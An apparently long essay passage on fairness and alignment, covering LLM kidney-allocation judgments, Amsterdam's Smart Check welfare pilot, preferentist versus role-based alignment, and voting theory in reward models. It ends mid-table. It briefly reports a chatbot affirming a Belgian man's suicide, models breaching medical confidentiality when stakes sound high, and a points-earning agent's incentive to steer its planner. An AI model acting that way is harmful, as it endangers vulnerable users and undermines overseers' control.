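Fairness covers more than error rates. In the classic research on customers, *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986), Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler surveyed people in Toronto and Vancouver by telephone. Of the respondents, 82% said it was unfair for a hardware shop to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm, but 79% accepted a grocer passing on a rise in the wholesale price of lettuce. The researchers concluded that people think customers are entitled to the usual terms and firms to their usual profit. By this standard, a firm may raise prices to protect its profit, but not just because customers have become more desperate.

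Another question in the survey described something close to a personalised price. A landlord learns that a tenant has taken a job near the house, so is unlikely to move, and raises the rent by $40 a month more than planned. Ninety-one percent of respondents judged this unfair. An algorithm that sets prices to maximise profit will search for this sort of information and exploit it without being told to.

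In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra used a pricing experiment at an online recruitment company to work out individual prices for its business customers. Personalised prices raised expected profit by 19% over the best single price. Customers as a whole were worse off, but over 60% benefited because the algorithm gave lower prices to those it estimated were willing to pay less. If most customers would call such a system unfair, as the rent question suggests, many would be objecting to a system that saves them money.

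They could still be right to object. People may reasonably not want a seller to study how badly they need something, even if they come out ahead this time. However, Kahneman and colleagues noted that people judge fairness by what is normal, so terms that seem unfair at first can come to seem fair once people get used to them. Many travellers now accept that two people on the same flight paid different fares. A firm that waited for survey respondents to approve of personalised prices might only have to keep charging those prices, which is the same problem as with later endorsement.

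### Who should get the kidney?

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people's judgments with those of nine language models on a simplified medical decision. Each question described two patients and asked which should get the only available kidney. The models, which included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, are all old by now, so current models may behave differently.

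The models mostly agreed with people when the patients differed in only one respect, preferring younger patients and lighter drinkers. But people favoured patients with more dependants, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured those with fewer and Gemini 1.5 Pro was inconsistent.

The models differed more from people when considerations conflicted. In one experiment, 289 people and the models compared eight kinds of patient, who were young or old, rare or frequent drinkers, and otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. People generally put age ahead of drinking, but many of the models did the reverse. Some models followed one consideration regardless of the others. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. People were more flexible, and sometimes chose an older patient over a young one who drank frequently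 and was in remission.

The researchers also used cases chosen because people disagree about them, and in these most models often chose differently from the majority. The models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add and to how much the patient would work afterwards, while people cared more about waiting time. Often, nothing else, such as having children to support, outweighed a record of serious crimes in the models' choices. A hospital that asked one of these models to rank patients would be applying a policy on transplants for criminals that nobody had decided on.

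People were also less predictable than the models. Across 14 choices, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority. Each model answered the questions 60 times, and only 0.2% to 6.2% of its answers went against its own usual choice or the choice of the majority it was compared with. When the researchers added a coin-flip option, people used it fairly often, but the models hardly ever did. Rewording the option, for instance as "both patients deserve the kidney", made little difference for most models.

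This consistency isn't obviously a fault. A patient's chance of a kidney shouldn't depend on which day someone runs the program, and two patients in the same position should get the same answer. But consistency has a drawback in close cases. Suppose 55% of people would give the kidney to one kind of patient and 45% to another. A model that always follows the majority would never choose the second kind. A coin flip would treat both kinds equally, which may be why some people chose it. The models' answers also didn't show that people were divided, so a doctor who saw only the answer wouldn't know there was anything to discuss.

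Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller language models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on other decisions by the same people. Training raised the accuracy of the best one, Qwen-3-14B, from 58.0% to 76.7%, but a decision tree trained on the same data got 77.6%. A decision tree is a series of simple questions, such as whether a patient is over a certain age, and anyone can read a small enough one. In this case an explicit model was at least as accurate as a language model, and a patient could see what counted against them.

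The trained models also learned to flip coins, but over 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. They seem to have learned that people are sometimes undecided without learning what makes them so.

This doesn't show that the models' values are worse than the public's. The respondents came mainly from rich Western countries, and the scenarios left out medical compatibility and the rules that real transplant systems follow. Drinking habits also arguably should count only where they affect the transplant's chances of success. On that view, both the models that always favoured lighter drinkers and many of the respondents were wrong.

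### Welfare claimants and everyone else

A government that asked the public how to use AI in welfare decisions would hear mostly from people who don't claim welfare. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) tested whether this matters. They asked people in the United States and Britain whether they preferred decisions by public servants or by an AI program that was faster but wrongly rejected more claims. For example, the program might decide a week sooner but make 5% more false rejections. Participants answered on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

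In the first study, of 987 Americans, claimants were on average 5.9 points less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide. An overall average would mostly hide this modest difference, because claimants made up about a fifth of the sample. It would be about 1.2 points from the non-claimants' average and 4.7 points from the claimants'.

The researchers also asked some participants to answer as the other group would. In a second study, of 1,462 people in Britain, they paid £0.03 for each prediction within 5 points of the other group's average. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the AI by 4.2 points. Claimants' predictions about non-claimants were off by only 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. Non-claimants who had claimed benefits before, knew claimants or expected to become claimants did no better than other non-claimants.

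Three pence is a small incentive, and in the other two studies both groups misjudged each other. In the first American study, which didn't pay for accuracy, claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points, while non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points. Both groups also made mistakes in the third study, in which 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. So it's reasonably clear that non-claimants misjudge claimants, but the evidence that claimants understand non-claimants well comes mainly from the British study.

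In the third study, Dong and colleagues found that claimants gave about half as much weight to speed as non-claimants did, and slightly less weight to accuracy. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about both. Even when they need money urgently, claimants may care less about a fast decision than about things the study didn't vary, such as being able to explain their situation to someone. The British participants as a whole slightly preferred public servants even when the AI was equally fast and accurate, and telling them that claimants could appeal didn't change their preferences. Similarly, people judge the same split of money less appropriate when a language model makes it.

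If a government used a language model to predict claimants' views instead of asking them, the predictions could be wrong in the same way as a sympathetic non-claimant's. The study didn't test this, but digital twins were more accepting of hiring algorithms than the people they represented.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair system

Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to build a fair system for checking welfare applications. The system, Smart Check, scored each application to decide whether an investigator should look into it. An investigation can involve handing over bank statements or letting officials into one's home, and in over half of cases the city finds nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors among those it did.

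Amsterdam began work on its welfare AI in 2019, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The developers chose a model whose reasoning people can inspect and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about applicants, such as their assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city consulted its data protection officer, a privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved.

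Comments from the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, led the city to drop some of the variables, including age. But in March 2022 the council said that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It also said that checking everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead with the experiment.

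The first test, on past applications, went badly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version of the model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
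| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on three of these measures, but it disadvantaged Dutch applicants on the second, because a flag was more likely to be wrong for them. The figures imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others, so the measures were bound to conflict. Those base rates depend on investigators' judgments, which the city admitted were subjective.

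The city chose to equalise the third measure, the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it reasoned that this spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice is defensible, but it doesn't protect innocent individuals equally. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, then at those base rates an innocent non-Dutch applicant would have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for an innocent Dutch applicant.

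To correct the bias, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. For example, they gave less weight to cases in which someone with a non-Western nationality had needed investigating. This nearly eliminated the gap on the city's chosen measure. But it widened the gap in how often flags were wrong, and made the model more biased against full-time parents, a group the correction wasn't designed to protect.

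The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, instead of fewer, and was hardly better at picking out the applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. In November 2023 the responsible official, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

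The impossibility result explains why the city couldn't satisfy every criterion, but not why the model failed in real use on the one the city had picked. Part of the problem was that the model flagged too many people, because over half of the training cases had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would easily have fixed that, but has no simple explanation for the reversed bias.

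The reversal may have been partly due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, a gap of about 22%. If the model were equally likely to wrongly flag women and men, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in seven. The real numbers may differ, but a pilot of this size couldn't measure the model's bias very precisely. The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing, which would have given a clearer answer but would have harmed more applicants.

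The accounts also differ on how the model was compared with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article says that a human reviewed the same applications during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the finding that the model did no better than caseworkers relies on a comparison with different applicants from an earlier period. The city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at choosing whom to investigate.

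After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, even though its own analysis had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the system, pointed out that going back was also a decision, and that the old process was biased too. Nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically, so the city was holding the model to a standard it had never applied to its staff. One argument for this is that a flaw in a model affects every applicant, while one caseworker's prejudice affects only some. But a needless home visit is no better for the applicant when a caseworker orders it.

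Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* (2026), says that discrimination really only shows up after it has happened. Amsterdam handled this fairly well. It looked for bias before and during the pilot, published enough for outsiders to check, and stopped when the results were bad. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its system flagged vulnerable groups more often.

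### Should public opinion set the standard?

Since there is no mathematical way to choose between fairness criteria, it seems natural to ask the public. Peng, Naecker and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical*, trace the idea of polling people about acceptable trade-offs back to 1971. They also warn that what people say they want often differs from what they choose when the choice has real consequences. They proposed an experiment in which workers transcribe handwriting and then vote on how to share out bonuses, with only half of the votes affecting anyone's pay. A city could learn something from a similar design, because most people who answer a survey about welfare checks know they won't be subject to them.

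Polls also record prejudice. If most residents thought that foreigners should face more checks, a capable model could predict this accurately, and a city that based its standard on public opinion would have to build that view into its system. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished between people's preferences about their own lives and their preferences about how others should be treated, and argued that counting the second kind can deny some people equal concern. Using this distinction, the city could count a claimant's wish to keep officials out of her home without counting a neighbour's wish to send them into foreigners' homes.

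The distinction suggests that a city should report claimants' views separately, not only as part of an average. Taxpayers still have a reasonable interest in who gets benefits, since they pay for them. The distinction also doesn't make claimants' views decisive. Some claimants might prefer no checks at all, and the manager of Smart Check's pilot thought the Participation Council would never have approved it.

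A sensible arrangement would let public opinion choose the standard within legal limits. Laws against discrimination can rule out standards that single out a group, however popular they are. Elected representatives can then decide, for example, whether needless investigations or the reliability of a flag should be equal across groups, and answer for that decision. In Amsterdam, the developers effectively made this decision when they chose a measure, and the city council heard about the project only in the month the pilot was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, said the council was being informed and not asked.

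Consultation has to come early enough to change plans. Fontes and Jansen (2025), in *Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities*, report that Amsterdam has often consulted people late, mainly to legitimise plans it had already made. Fontes and Jansen instead combined an online survey, with 331 complete responses, and workshops for 30 older residents and representatives of youth organisations, whom surveys tend to miss. Participants almost unanimously accepted air-quality sensors but opposed predictive systems for law enforcement. They also thought that fair allocation of resources justified AI better than efficiency did.

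These groups were small, and a welfare check isn't quite law enforcement. But people in the workshops could object to a system's purpose, which they couldn't do in a survey about error rates. The Participation Council's main objection was to the purpose. Its members thought the existing process discriminated, and they wanted the city to deal with rising living costs and its distrust of claimants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but hadn't applied. That system would make mistakes too, and its error rates would probably differ between groups, but a wrong flag would lead to an unnecessary offer of help.

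## Should a system follow preferences or the standards of its role?

A fairness criterion limits how a system may treat groups, but it doesn't determine what the system should do for the person asking. Suppose Anna, who is waiting for a new knee, asks the hospital's agent for an operating slot this Thursday. Ben, another knee patient, already has that slot. They have the same urgency score, but Ben has waited two months longer, and the hospital has already cancelled his operation once. Anna says the pain keeps her awake. The agent could try to satisfy both patients' preferences as well as possible, or it could do what a good scheduler would, and the two approaches might lead to different decisions.

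### What preferentists believe

Alignment researchers have mostly worked with preferences. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely on preferences as a stand-in. Their review builds on a critique by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, who call this approach preferentist and divide it into four theses:

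- People behave roughly as if they were maximising a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes they prefer.
- A rational agent maximises expected utility, which is the average utility of an action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Designers should build and analyse AI systems by this standard.
- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
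- An AI system that serves several people should do the same for their combined preferences.

Preferentism lets Anna decide what is good for Anna, so no official has to. It also gives researchers something to measure, because people's choices and ratings are easy to collect. To turn choices into utilities, researchers often use a formula called Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people usually, but not always, pick what they prefer. For a choice between Thursday and a later date, it is:

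P(Thursday) = e^(β × U₁) / (e^(β × U₁) + e^(β × U₂))

U₁ and U₂ are the utilities of Thursday and the later date, and β measures how reliably people pick the better option. If β is 0, they choose at random. Suppose 73% of patients like Anna choose the earlier date. That fits a utility gap of 1 and a β of 1, but it fits a gap of 2 and a β of 0.5 equally well, so a program can't distinguish a mild preference from a strong one that people act on carelessly. It also fits a gap of −1 and a β of −1, which would mean that patients want to wait but usually pick the wrong date.

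The last explanation is implausible, but choices alone can't rule it out, so designers have to add assumptions about how people make mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, so that a considered choice counts for more than a hasty one. A more capable system could probably apply such assumptions better, so this problem isn't a strong reason to abandon preferences.

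### The reasons behind a preference

A ranking of options doesn't include the reasons behind it. Anna may want Thursday because of the pain, or because her sister can look after her that week. Her ranking is the same either way, but if Thursday is impossible, the reason determines what to offer instead. She needs the next free date if she is in pain, but may be better off with a later one if she depends on her sister.

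A preferentist can reply that Anna also has preferences about more detailed outcomes, such as an operation on Friday without her sister, and that an agent that knew how she ranked them all would make the right offer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that a full list of rankings would be enormous and give little guidance in a new situation. But a capable language model doesn't need the list, since it can ask Anna why she wants Thursday and work out the rest. Their objection is therefore a good one against storing only rankings, but it is weaker against serving what people want.

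Reasons also matter when the agent has to justify its decision. If Ben loses his slot because Anna's joint is deteriorating, he can check the claim and perhaps accept it. He has much less to assess if he is told only that Anna wanted it more. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about public disputes. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, the rankings make the dispute look like a difference in taste, although each side has arguments that the other could answer.

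### Values with no common scale

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without considering them equally good. One test is to improve one option slightly, say by adding a small sum of money. If the two options were equally good to the person, the money would decide the choice, but often it doesn't. A utility function can't represent this, because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

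Some decision theorists consider these gaps irrational because other people could exploit them. Suppose Anna can't rank a local operation in June against one with a distant specialist in March. She has a June date with a private room, and someone offers to swap it for the March operation. She has no preference, so she accepts. She is then offered a June date on a shared ward in place of March, and she accepts for the same reason. She has lost the private room and gained nothing.

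Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work showing that Anna can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. She would then refuse the second swap without having to invent a ranking of June and March. So an agent that helps her choose can lay out the two options and leave the decision to her. Better prediction wouldn't change this, because she may have no preference to predict until she decides.

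The best preferentist reply is that people constantly trade values off against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where they don't object to using a single score. A hospital also has to produce one schedule, whether or not everything in it is comparable. The agent can let Anna choose her own surgeon, but when it has to choose between her and Ben, it can't leave the decision to either of them.

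Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also like AI systems to have some gaps in their own preferences, for safety. An agent that earns points for every instruction it completes has a reason to steer the planner towards giving it easy ones. An agent with no preference about which instruction it receives would not have that reason, but could still do each job well. They say it is unclear how to build such agents at scale.

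### Which preferences should count?

Expected utility theory explains how to pursue an aim but places almost no limits on what the aim may be. It requires preferences to be consistent, so someone who prefers March to April and April to May must also prefer March to May. But a patient who wants a neighbour to suffer as long as possible can also have consistent preferences.

Preferentists can respond by counting only informed preferences, the ones people would have if they knew the facts and reasoned well. Anna might withdraw her request if she knew that taking Thursday would mean a second cancellation for Ben. But Gabriel points out, following David Hume, that someone can be fully informed, reason well and still want to harm themselves or others. Edelman and colleagues add that every such correction relies on a standard from outside the person's preferences. Someone has to decide what counts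 as full information, or whether addiction disqualifies a choice.

That is true, but I don't think it defeats preferentism, since every position in this debate relies on some outside standards. A preferentist who discounts only preferences that come from false beliefs or addiction needs far fewer of them than someone with a complete theory of the good life.

Preferentists can also consider people's preferences about rules, not just about individual slots. The hospital could ask patients how they want the agent to handle requests like Anna's before any of them knows whose slot is at stake. Most would presumably not want it to give their slot to whoever pushes hardest. The agent would then follow a standard for schedulers, which brings preferentism much closer to its main rival, even if the standard got its authority from what patients want.

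### What schedulers, nurses and advisers owe people

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow the standards of its role, which the people with a stake in the system should negotiate. They argue that developers already do something like this. Raters who compare a language model's answers usually judge how truthful each one is or how well it follows instructions, not which one they would enjoy, so their ratings are evidence about a standard for assistants.

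*The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) criticises alignment research for paying little attention to professional ethics, and cites the view that doctors' special duties come from the function of medicine. Even honesty requires different things in different professions. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026), in *ContextAdapt*, note that British guidance lets doctors withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient. A lawyer may not knowingly mislead a court, even to help a client. An AI system couldn't derive either rule from an instruction to be honest.

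In Anna's case, a good scheduler would presumably be impartial between patients, follow the clinicians' urgency scores, keep promised dates unless there was a strong reason to change them, and tell Anna nothing about Ben. A good nurse would treat her sleeplessness as a symptom to assess, whether or not it got her an earlier date. An adviser would have other duties to her. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers of AI assistants owe users loyalty, care, good faith and candour, the duties the law places on trustees and others who look after someone else's affairs. Lange thinks they owe these duties even when a breach causes no harm.

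These roles can conflict. A loyal adviser would argue for Anna to get Thursday, while an impartial scheduler can't favour her over Ben. Hospitals can give these roles to different people, but a single AI agent may talk to every patient and also draw up the schedule. The hospital has to decide which role the agent has and tell Anna, who may otherwise think it is on her side.

### Do models know these standards?

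Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 107 scenarios about honesty, autonomy and confidentiality. They based the right answers on 24 documents, mostly professional codes and regulations, from medicine, law, finance and national security. The models scored an average of 95.9% for recommending what the documents required, but they were much less likely to give the relevant professional reason. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave it in 76.9% of its answers and Gemma 2 27B in 25.6%.

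A second experiment varied the stakes without changing what the rules required, and some models still changed their answers. Llama 3.1 70B scored 100% on medical honesty when the stakes were high but 8.8% when they were low, mostly because it didn't volunteer information that seemed minor. Gemma 3 27B's score on medical confidentiality fell from 92.5% to 30.0% as the stakes rose. Models seemed to disclose more when a situation sounded serious, whether or not the rules allowed it. A scheduling agent with this tendency might tell Anna about Ben's condition if she sounded desperate enough.

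Three of the tested AI models judged the answers, without being told which model had written each one, and no professional checked the scenarios. But newer and larger models didn't consistently do better, which gives some reason to doubt that capability alone will solve the problem.

### Values behind the request

Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to use "thick models of value". These would record what a value is for and how it relates to other values, and would separate lasting values from passing wants, addictions and slogans. If a user asks for help with "healthy living", for example, an assistant might find out whether the user cares about living a long time or about enjoying physical activity.

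They think institutions lose this information by reducing values to numbers. On social media, a user's wish for connection becomes an engagement score, then a count of daily users, then quarterly revenue. Something similar could happen to Anna. She wants to walk without pain, but the government tracks whether she waits more than 18 weeks, and the hospital measures how fully it uses its operating theatres.

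Edelman and colleagues also find written principles inadequate. If a student asks an AI system for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" could mean providing them, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without giving the answers. A longer document can settle this case, but they argue that without some structure relating the principles to each other, nobody can predict how the system will handle the next case.

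Their most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method by Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in choosing an answer. Someone who starts with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" may end up talking about whether the girl can consult people she trusts. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one such value to another. These judgments form a graph of which values people consider wisest in that situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

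That is an impressive result for such a divisive question, but the method filters out ideological slogans and values that only serve some further end, and someone has to decide which answers fit those descriptions. A devout participant might insist that obeying scripture is the value and that consulting trusted people is only a way to do it. Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models are still mostly theoretical. Better language models would make the interviews cheaper and more perceptive, but they might also become better at leading people to values they didn't have before.

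### Reading a society's institutions

Gillian Hadfield, an economist who taught law for decades, objects both to extracting preferences from people and to giving an AI system a fixed constitution. Hadfield (2025) argues in *Alignment is social* that groups hold together through shared judgments about what is acceptable, which institutions keep producing and revising. These institutions include courts, but also everyday conversations, such as whether a colleague should have left the milk out. A constitution depends on them too, because phrases like "due process" mean little without judges and procedures to settle disputes about their meaning.

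On this view, an AI system should learn to predict what a community's institutions would accept, and keep checking as they change. Hadfield gives the example of a worker who earns a dollar for each box carried across a room. If a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it, even though the contract doesn't cover vases, because the worker can imagine how the employer, the courts and the neighbours would judge breaking it. Some norms change too fast for a stored list to stay current, as norms about wearing masks did during the COVID-19 pandemic. Hadfield suggests building services that an AI agent could consult for a quick ruling, and having juries of ordinary citizens judge its behaviour.

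Capability matters more for this proposal than for the others, because an agent that misreads the institutions has no fixed document to consult instead. The evidence that models can tell a norm from a habit is mixed. In tests by Wynn and colleagues, who include Hadfield, agents copied a group's habits along with its rule. By contrast, when Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight rules and gave the simulated customers an irrelevant habit, the model performed perfectly on six of the rules and never mistook the habit for the rule. This suggests that stronger models can sometimes make the distinction, though the test used only rules this model had already mastered.

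### Who gets Thursday?

Gabriel's list of possible alignment targets helps show how much the choice of target matters. The table applies the list and the three newer proposals to Anna's request.

| What the agent follows | What it might do |
|---|---|
| Anna's instructions | Give her Thursday |
| Her intentions | Find any early date, if she asked for Thursday only because it was soon |
| Preferences shown by behaviour | Give her Thursday if she phones daily and Ben never does |
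| Informed preferences | Give her Thursday only if she would still want it knowing what it would cost Ben |
| Interests | Compare what waiting would do to each patient's health |
| Values | Apply a moral principle, such as priority for the worst-off |
| The standards of a scheduler | Leave Ben's slot alone, offer Anna the next cancellation and ask a nurse to assess her pain |
| A thick model of her values | Find out what she wants the earlier date for, and whether something else would help |
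| Living institutions | Predict what staff, patients and the complaints process would accept, and ask if unsure |

Gabriel developed his list mainly for one person with one agent, so Ben hardly appears in the first four rows. An agent guided by interests can consider Ben's too, but it still needs a way to decide whose should prevail. Anna may also have no right to something that is in her interest. Gabriel therefore favours values, meaning principles that a person or society endorses. These principles can let Anna direct the agent within limits that protect other people.

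The obvious next step is to ask Ben whether he would swap. If he is happy to, most of these approaches allow it, but they may disagree about who gets his Thursday slot. A preferentist who considers only Anna and Ben would let them trade, while an impartial scheduler might have to offer the slot to Carl, who has waited longer than Anna but didn't think to ask.

The disagreement is sharper if Ben refuses. Suppose Anna would gain 6 points of utility from the move and Ben would lose 4. Adding up their preferences favours Anna, while a scheduler's standards still favour Ben. A careful preferentist would also count the other patients, who would learn that a promised date isn't safe. If 20 of them each lost 0.2 points, the total loss, including Ben's, would be 8, and Ben would keep his slot.

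The two views can agree, but the preferentist needs a much harder calculation to reach the same decision. The agent would have to estimate 22 people's feelings, and Anna could change the result by sounding more desperate. The scheduler only has to check whether there is a clinical reason to move Ben. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count this among the practical advantages of norms. A more capable agent could make better estimates, which would weaken the advantage but not remove it, since Anna would still have a reason to exaggerate.

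### New roles and unjust ones

Role standards are less helpful when people disagree about what the role is. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) argue in *Honesty and Its Limits* that this is true of general-purpose AI assistants. Anthropic describes Claude as something like a "brilliant friend" with expert knowledge, OpenAI plans a tool that can act, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants a predictor with no agency. Users treat the same assistant as a doctor, lawyer, therapist or romantic partner.

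Nejati-Mehr and colleagues discuss a Belgian man who died by suicide after a chatbot confirmed that his death would reduce his carbon footprint. A professor could honestly discuss such a claim in an ethics seminar. A friend would want to know why the person was asking, and a therapist might refuse to answer. An assistant that treats a cry for help as a research question could do terrible harm with an answer that would be honest in a seminar.

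The objection is strong against general-purpose assistants but weaker against the hospital's agent, because the hospital can define the agent's job and announce it. Patients will still sometimes raise things outside that job. Anna might mention chest pain in a message about dates, and a good scheduler who isn't a nurse still has to pass that on at once. A more capable model would be better at noticing such shifts, but it couldn't settle what people may expect of a general-purpose assistant, because developers and users haven't agreed on that.

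The standards of an established role may be settled but wrong. An agent that learned the role by watching the Dutch planners might reward frequent callers and invent emergencies. A member of Hadfield's audience worried that institutions could drift away from what people want if AI agents replace the humans who now carry out institutional decisions. Hadfield agreed that institutions can go badly wrong, citing the political influence that American corporations gained through their legal rights. But she replied that AI agents can follow institutions without having a say in them. This doesn't fully answer the worry, because institutions sometimes change when a clerk or nurse refuses to apply a bad rule, and replacing that person with an agent that reliably follows the rule removes that check.

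Preferentists could say they are better placed to notice injustice, because they listen to the people whom a standard harms. Edelman and colleagues think the opposite. They argue that if preferences are all there is, the rejection of slavery looks like an arbitrary change in taste rather than progress. But a preferentist can answer that enslaved people always had preferences, and the injustice was not counting those preferences.

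Zhi-Xuan and colleagues try to deal with unjust standards by requiring that the people affected could fairly agree to them, an idea from contractualism. This at least gives the hospital a way to criticise its own habits. The hospital could tell Ben openly that he may lose his slot to a patient whose condition has become more urgent, and he might accept that rule even if he disliked the result. But it couldn't admit to him that planners invent emergencies to cover their mistakes, because the excuse works only on patients who don't know it is invented.

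## How can conflicting preferences and claims be weighed?

Suppose the hospital asks its patients which rule the scheduling agent should follow. The options are sickest first (S), longest wait first (W) and a lottery among everyone who is medically ready (L). Even an agent that knew what every patient wanted would need a way to turn their conflicting answers into one rule. It could count votes, add up ratings or look for terms that everyone could accept. These methods can produce different winners from the same opinions.

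### A vote that goes round in circles

Imagine that the patients form three groups of equal size:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | W | L |
| 2 | W | L | S |
| 3 | L | S | W |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer S to W, so S beats W by two to one. Groups 1 and 2 prefer W to L, and groups 2 and 3 prefer L to S, so W beats L and L beats S by the same margin. Each group's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whichever rule the hospital adopts, there is another that two-thirds of patients prefer.

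The hospital might try to settle this with two rounds of voting. If S faces W first and the winner faces L, the final winner is L. If W faces L first, the final winner is S, and if L faces S first, it is W. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore chooses the rule.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. Arrow's theorem is about methods that turn any possible set of individual rankings, of three or more options, into one consistent group ranking. No such method can meet all of these conditions:

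- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking puts it higher.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, not on what they think of a third.
- There is no dictator, meaning one person whose preferences always decide the group's.

The theorem assumes that the method already has everyone's complete ranking, so better predictions of what people want don't avoid its result. But it doesn't mean that every vote goes wrong or that all methods are equally bad. Majority voting meets all three conditions when there are only two options. It also works with more options if people's preferences follow a suitable pattern. For example, if the hospital asked what share of theatre time to reserve for urgent cases, most people would probably have a favourite share and like other shares less the further they were from it. Majority votes can't go in circles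 if everyone's preferences follow this pattern.

Arrow's theorem also doesn't cover methods that use ratings instead of rankings, or that choose at random. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a random method called a maximal lottery. It sets each option's chance of winning so that no alternative would be more popular than the random result on average. For the three groups above, each rule gets a one-in-three chance. If one rule beat both others, the lottery would always choose it.

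### How a reward model pools its raters

Developers who train a language model on human judgments face the same problem, whether or not they think of it as voting. The raters compare pairs of answers, and the reward model has to produce one score for each answer even when the raters disagree. The usual way to fit these scores is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

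Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores, and P(A over B) is the predicted chance that a rater prefers A. Equal scores give A a 50% chance, and a one-point lead gives it a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

The formula has the same form as Boltzmann rationality, which describes one person who sometimes picks the wrong option. When developers fit it to ratings from many people, they treat disagreement between those people as one person's inconsistency. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this imaginary person a "mythical user". The mythical user's preferences also depend on who the raters are. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if the raters are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the trained model doesn't follow society's preferences.

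With unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer, a reward model fitted this way ranks answers by their average win rate against the other candidates. This is equivalent to an 18th-century voting method called the Borda count. Suppose 60% of raters rank the hospital's rules S, W, L, and 40% rank them W, L, S:

| | Against S | Against W | Against L | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
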